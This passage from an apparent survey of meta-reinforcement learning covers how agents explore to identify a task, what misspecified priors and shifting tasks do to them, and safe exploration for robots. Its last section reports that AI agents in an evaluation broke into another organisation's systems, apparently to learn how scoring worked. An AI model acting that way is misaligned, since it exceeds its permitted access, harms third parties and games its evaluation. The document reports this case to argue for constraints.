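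This doesn't show that the agent gives up reward to gather that evidence, because in Mastermind a sensible attempt to win also narrows down the code. The maze tests exploration more directly, since the agent sees only the four cells next to it and has nine moves per episode. After failing the first episode, the ORBIT agent reached an average of 4.69 new cells in the second, compared with 4.11 for the agent trained on single episodes and 1.64 for the untrained model. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from learning to play games at all, and training over several episodes added only a little.

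### Search without feedback

In many tasks, nobody tells the agent whether its first attempt was right. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* presents MR-Search, a method for this case. The agent answers a question by searching Wikipedia, reflects on its answer, then searches and answers again. During training it finds out which answers were correct, but afterward it has to judge for itself whether an answer needs changing.

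With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search correctly answered an average of 46.0% of questions across seven question sets, compared with 42.1% for a standard method trained on single attempts. Removing credit from later episodes lowered its score to 43.8%, so this credit accounts for more than half of the gain.

A variant gives no reward for the first two of four episodes, as E-RL² does. This raised accuracy on ASearcher's long searches from 41.3% to 43.2%. It lowered accuracy on the other seven sets, by 4.2 points on one and by 0.3 to 2.1 points on the rest. Withholding early reward therefore makes sense only if the agent is unlikely to find the answer without a long investigation.

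*MAGE* (2026) goes further and rewards only the final episode of a series. It trains agents against a pool of opponents, with one opponent per series, so an agent can use the early episodes to find out how that opponent plays.

### Separating the two skills

A simple control for LaMer would be to move the mines between episodes. An agent that had only become better at retrying would do just as well, while one that relied on remembering where the mines were would lose its advantage. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

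One can also keep the hidden fact the same but change the problem between rounds, so that repeating an old plan no longer works. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) does this in seven text games, in which the agent plays ten rounds that share a hidden pattern. In one version of a number-guessing game, for example, the agent must find a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always one of the same three numbers. An agent that notices this can try those three first instead of repeatedly halving the range.

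Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B either on single rounds or on whole series of rounds, with the reward totalled over the series. Averaged over six games, training on series earned 39% more than training on single rounds. With patterns that the agent hadn't met in training, the advantage was 26%. In new games, the series-trained agent earned 14% more than the untrained model, but they didn't compare it with single-round training there, so it may just have become better at playing games.

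They then measured exploration and exploitation separately. One agent plays the first few rounds, and another takes over its record and plays the rest. Changing the first agent shows how useful its exploration was, while changing the second shows how well it uses the record. In number guessing, they replaced agents trained on single rounds with agents trained on series:

- Replacing the agent that gathered the record raised later reward by 0.7–17.4%.
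- Replacing the agent that used the record raised it by 13.0–30.1%.

The ranges cover four points at which the second agent took over and two choices of partner. Training improved both skills, but improved the use of evidence more than exploration. However, number guessing leaves little room for better exploration, because an agent learns each hidden number just by solving the round. Mittal and colleagues also found improvements in both skills in their other games, but which skill improved more varied by game.

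None of this shows whether an agent chooses an action for the information it brings. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) propose testing this directly by offering the agent two actions that are about equally good for the task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one. They also suggest checking whether an agent that has observed its environment predicts it better than one that has not. They argue that an agent has not been shown to be curious until it passes such tests.

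Another test would be to vary the number of attempts and tell the agent how many it has. An agent that explores for later benefit should stop exploring when it knows it is on its last attempt, as the signpost agent does on its last step, while an agent that merely varies its attempts has no reason to change. LaMer and ORBIT both train with a fixed maximum of three episodes, and neither paper reports running this test.

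Some newer studies measure the search itself. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks how many places an agent visits, how often it returns to them, and how often looking around reveals something new. Its agent did better than a GiGPO agent on all three measures and took fewer steps. *METTA* (2026) studies maze-running agents that aren't language models, and reports the pattern one would expect from learned exploration. As training went on, the agent searched more of the maze in its first episode and headed more directly for the goal in later ones.

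### Larger models

The experiments with LaMer, ORBIT, MR-Search, PivoARL and LatentGym all trained models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and there seem to be no comparable published experiments on much larger models. Lin and colleagues found that ORBIT's gains grew as model size increased from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters, mostly in the third episode. They chose each model's best checkpoint by its success in the test games, which somewhat inflates these scores. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much larger model released in December 2025.

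Larger models don't automatically learn from one round to the next. Mittal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all now well behind the best models, on LatentGym without further training. In number guessing, all three often went back to halving the whole range, even after the same few answers had come up repeatedly. In one series, Gemini wrote before its tenth round that the earlier answers had all fallen between 1,461 and 2,278, then guessed 5,365. The models sometimes did worse when the instructions stated the pattern, because they followed it too rigidly.

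The kind of feedback in training also affects what an agent learns. Mittal and colleagues trained some agents with only a report of success or failure after each round, and others with the correct answer as well. The agents trained without the answers did better overall because they still coped when the answers were missing, whereas those that had always received them did much worse without them.

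## When does exploring to identify the task mislead or do harm?

Exploring to identify the task misleads an agent if its training left out the true task, or if the task changes partway through the trial. It does harm if a test causes irreversible damage, or a loss to someone else that the agent's reward doesn't count.

### When the true task is missing

Bayes' rule compares only the tasks an agent knows about. If the true task isn't among them, the agent usually becomes confident in whichever known task best predicts the evidence. Suppose an agent learned in training that an action succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, but in its new task the action succeeds 60% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each failure divides them by four. If the agent starts with even odds, then after 12 successes and 8 failures it is 99.6% sure that the rate is 80%, and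 more evidence will usually make it surer.

The agent can notice from the same record that none of its candidate tasks fits. If the rate really were 80%, it would see 12 or fewer successes in 20 tries only about 3% of the time, and 60 or fewer in 100 tries less than once in 100,000 times. To notice this, the agent has to check how well its best guess predicts the evidence, not just whether that guess beats the others.

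An agent loses less if it knows every task and has only the probabilities wrong. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two agents that use Thompson sampling, one with the true prior and one with a wrong prior. Their average total rewards differ by at most

2 × H² × ε × B

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions in the same task. The distance between the priors, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks.

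The wrong prior changes the agent's action on any step with probability at most 2ε, so the chance that it changes any action during a trial of H steps is at most 2Hε. Once it has, the agent could lose up to B on every step, or HB over the whole trial. The expected loss is therefore at most 2H²εB. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a ten-step trial with ε at 0.01 has an expected loss of at most 2 points out of a possible 10. With ε at 0.05, the limit is 10 points, which is the most the agent could lose anyway. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss grows in proportion to H²ε.

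A Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive than this. With rewards between 0 and 1, changing the prior by ε changes any policy's average total reward by at most εH. An agent that picks the best policy for the wrong prior therefore loses at most 2εH, or 0.2 points in the first example. But these limits apply to averages over tasks, so if a missing task appears in one trial in 100, the average loss stays small even if the agent fails completely in every such trial.

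In a very long trial, the agent only has to give the true task some small probability at the start, because the evidence eventually corrects its initial errors. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is little help in a short trial. For example, a news site can recommend only a few articles before a new reader leaves.

A wrong prior can also make an agent run the wrong test. In one experiment, a bandit had 20 arms and 16 possible tasks, and pulling one of four special arms could identify the task. Nine trials in ten used one of four tasks, which the first special arm almost always revealed. An agent that looked one step ahead and knew these probabilities nearly always pulled that arm first. When the same agent assumed that all 16 tasks were equally likely, it spread its first pull evenly over the four special arms. A third version acted at random in an initial batch of trials, counted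 how often each task came up, and soon learned to pull the right arm. Counting corrects wrong probabilities, but the agent needed a list of the possible tasks.

### Continuing to learn in an unfamiliar task

A neural agent usually has no explicit list of tasks, but it has a similar weakness. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, explain that when a network has learned the whole procedure for adapting, nothing guarantees that the procedure works on unfamiliar evidence. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, improves the fit to new data whether or not the task resembles earlier ones. Their method, MIER, uses it as follows:

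1. The agent collects 200 or 400 steps of experience in the new task.
2. It adjusts a short code for the task by gradient descent until a model using that code predicts the rewards and, where the dynamics vary, the next states.
3. The policy receives the code. If the task is familiar, the agent can stop here.
4. If not, the agent takes stored experience from its training tasks and uses the model to work out what would have happened in the new one. It then trains its policy further on these invented results.

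The model could be wrong too, so MIER holds back a fifth of the new data to test it, and generates synthetic results only if the model predicts that data well enough. The table shows how far the test tasks lay from the training tasks. The comparisons use three training runs.

| Simulated animal | Training tasks | Test tasks | MIER against earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | 0–2.5 m/s | 2.5–3 m/s | equal to the best |
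| Cheetah, target speed | 0–1.5 m/s | 2.5–3 m/s | better than all |
| Four-legged "ant", direction | three quarters of a circle | the other quarter | much better |
| Cheetah, reversed joints | three of the first five | the sixth and two others | better |
| Ant, reversed joints | four of the first seven | the eighth and three others | better |

On the ant with reversed joints, MIER did only about as well as PEARL until it added the invented results. Adjusting the code isn't enough if the policy has never seen a similar one. Every method also did worse on tasks further from those in training.

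Gradient steps don't guarantee success, though. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes tests of MAML on a simple navigation problem, with one gradient step in each new task. A slight shift in the range of training goals ruined the agent's performance on other goals, and training on the entire test range didn't fix this. More gradient steps also can't supply missing evidence. If the signpost agent's first 200 steps were all C, MIER would have no evidence about A and B to learn from.

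*RL³*, by Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, adds ordinary reinforcement learning to RL². While the agent acts, a second routine estimates the value of each action in the present task from scratch and gives the agent these estimates along with its history. If the agent's learned way of reading the history fails, it can use the estimates. RL³ earned more reward than RL² over long trials and did better on unfamiliar tasks. But the estimates take time to become accurate, so the agent has to explore an unfamiliar task for longer.

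Designers can also choose harder training tasks. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent trained on the tasks it handled worst, each defined by two numbers between −3 and 3. On tasks at the edge of a wider range, from −5 to 5, it came closer to the best possible reward than agents trained on randomly drawn tasks. But no training set covers every task, and *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* calls for methods that "fail gracefully" outside it. The signpost agent would do this by going back to C as soon as neither known task fits what it has seen.

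### When the task changes during the trial

If an agent assumes that its task is fixed, the evidence it gathered before a change counts against the new task afterwards. For example, an action might succeed 80% of the time in the first task and 20% in the second. An agent that has seen 30 more successes than failures when the task changes then needs 30 more failures than successes to return to even odds between the two tasks, which takes about 50 tries.

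The agent can avoid this by allowing for change in its belief. If the task has a 5% chance of swapping at each step, then before each new result

new belief in task 1 = 0.95 × old belief in task 1 + 0.05 × old belief in task 2

The belief can no longer exceed 95% before a result, and two failures in a row lower even a confident agent's belief to slightly below 50%. But the agent sometimes suspects a change when it has only had bad luck.

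Information is also less valuable when the task can change. Suppose the two signpost tasks swap with probability c before each step. An agent that knew the task one step ago expects a reward of 1 − 10c from acting on that knowledge. When c is 0.05, this is 0.5, compared with 0.4 from C, so reading the sign is worthwhile only in trials of more than 25 steps, rather than more than 5 when the task is fixed. If c is above 0.06, the agent should always take C, because what it reads is too likely to be out of date by the next step.

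In this example, A and B keep revealing the current task, so an agent using them doesn't need to read the sign again. But an agent won't notice a change that affects only actions it isn't taking. A cook who always uses the left burner won't notice that someone has repaired the right one, so she has to try it again from time to time.

*DynaMITE-RL* (2024) addresses tasks that stay fixed within a session and may change between sessions. The agent doesn't know how many sessions there will be, but it learns how one task tends to follow another, so it can begin a new session with a prediction of the next task. *BAPR* (2026) presents a narrower approach for robots, in which the designer knows what kinds of change are possible. If a motor might reverse direction, for example, the agent only has to work out whether it has, and can then adjust its commands without learning a new policy.

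In Kamienny and colleagues' CartPole tests, IMPORT lost 3 points of average reward when the task could change, while posterior sampling and an ordinary recurrent network each lost about 8. But CartPole is a favourable case, because an agent can detect any change as soon as it tries to balance the pole.

### When nobody can undo a test

Many guarantees about exploration assume ergodicity, which *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines as the agent's ability to eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. According to the paper, most physical systems violate this assumption and would break before the agent had explored much.

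DREAM's guarantee that one long exploring episode can recover everything relevant depends on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other. Liu and colleagues say that a designer can drop this assumption by allowing more exploring episodes, and DREAM did nearly as well as possible in tests that violated it. More episodes help because each one starts with the environment restored. A simulator can do this, but if a robot breaks a jar in a customer's kitchen, the jar will still be broken in the next episode.

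Suppose ergodicity fails because the wrong choice between A and B ends all further reward as well as losing 9. If A and B are equally likely to be right, trying A in a ten-step trial now earns 0.5 on average instead of 5, while reading the sign still earns 7. Without a sign, trying A would be worthwhile only in trials of more than 45 steps, compared with nine or more before.

When the loss is permanent, the agent also needs more certainty before trying A if it has more steps left, because it has more to lose. To choose A over the sign, its belief in task 1 must exceed 0.84 with ten steps left and 0.97 with 100. When the agent could recover from a mistake, having more steps left never made it demand more certainty.

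Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying an action however often it has failed, because in some possible environment the next attempt would bring the highest reward forever. If some of those attempts each have at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 of them with probability at most 37% and 500 with probability at most 0.7%. In the end the agent is either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself, and for a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing much of its ability to act. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the highest reward forever.

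This result doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, which can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a safe action that always earns 0.5 and a second action that earns nothing until an unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this step will never come. Testing the second action once at the start is worthwhile. If it still earns nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever earn anything is below 1%, and the agent should stop testing it. The agent may then miss a better option forever, but it has to accept that risk if some mistakes could destroy it.

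### Limiting what the agent may try

Training can also remove an agent's incentive to be careful. First-Explore trains its exploring policy only to improve later episodes, and Norman and Clune warn that this policy doesn't avoid negative rewards. A robot chef trying a new recipe might endanger people or damage the kitchen, even if its reward function penalises both. Norman and Clune propose adding a safety penalty to the exploring policy's objective, but did not test this.

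An agent that is only penalized for damage will still cause it if the information seems valuable enough, so a designer may instead use a constraint to limit the risk. Suppose the sign is right only 80% of the time, and the designer forbids any pull with more than a 1% chance of losing 9. The agent must keep reading until one answer leads by four, which takes 6.6 readings on average. In a long trial it earns about H − 20, compared with H − 5 for an agent that reads once and acts. The constraint cuts the chance of a wrong first pull from 20% to 0.4% but lowers the reward by about 15 points, which makes sense only if the real damage is much worse than a loss of 9.

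Khattar, Ding and Sel (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove limits on constraint violations averaged over many tasks, with tighter limits when the tasks are more alike. A limit on the average still allows a serious violation in one task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring every policy the agent tries in the real task to satisfy the constraint, including policies it uses only to learn.

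Another approach is to preserve the agent's ability to recover. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* presents an algorithm that considers only policies it can guarantee will preserve this ability, and picks the one that explores most. This restriction can rule out the best way to explore, but in a simulation of Martian terrain the algorithm still explored better than classical methods.

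Cohen and colleagues leave exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be very good at the task, but must be someone who won't cause the damage the designer fears. A mentor who doesn't recognise that an action is dangerous may still avoid it because it is unfamiliar.

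### Safe tests for robots

Engineers who train robots in simulation often need to find out a real robot's mass, friction or motor strength. They measure how informative a motion is by its Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the unknown property would noticeably change what the robot observes. The variance of an unbiased estimate of that property is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information.

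Suppose a robot's measured response is θ times the strength of its push, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A push of strength u provides u² units of Fisher information about θ. To estimate θ with a standard error of 0.1, the robot needs 100 units, which it can get from 25 pushes of strength 2 or 100 pushes of strength 1. So it can replace hard pushes with a larger number of gentle ones. But gentle pushes don't reveal properties that appear only under strain, such as the force at which a foot slips.

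*ASID* (2024) describes a robot that learns an exploring policy to maximise Fisher information, so the search for information shapes its movements. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) and *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) instead optimise the commands given to a robot's trained policy. The 2026 method keeps that policy fixed to make data collection safer, since the robot keeps moving in ways it has already learned. Engineers search in simulation for the most informative sequence of commands, run it on the real robot, and estimate the unknown properties from the recording. The robot could still fall, because a policy that is stable in simulation may be unstable on a robot whose properties nobody has yet measured.

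A robot may also need fewer tests than its number of unknown properties suggests. *Learning What Matters* (2026) compares 26 robots and reports that a few critical physical parameters can contain most of the information. A robot that concentrates on those parameters has less need to try every kind of motion.

### When others bear the loss

An agent may also see little reason to limit its exploration when the harm falls on others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry involving the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that AI agents that broke into another organisation's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Judging whether information is worth gathering has to include harms that the reward omits.

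In the signpost example, reading the sign earns the agent 0.6H − 3 more points than always taking C, which is 3 points in a ten-step trial and 57 in a 100-step trial. If each reading also did 10 points of harm to a bystander, the harm would outweigh the gain in the short trial but not in the long one, and the agent would still read the sign in both. A designer who can estimate the harm can subtract it from the reward. If nobody can estimate it, or if the bystander hasn't agreed to bear it, the designer should forbid the action.
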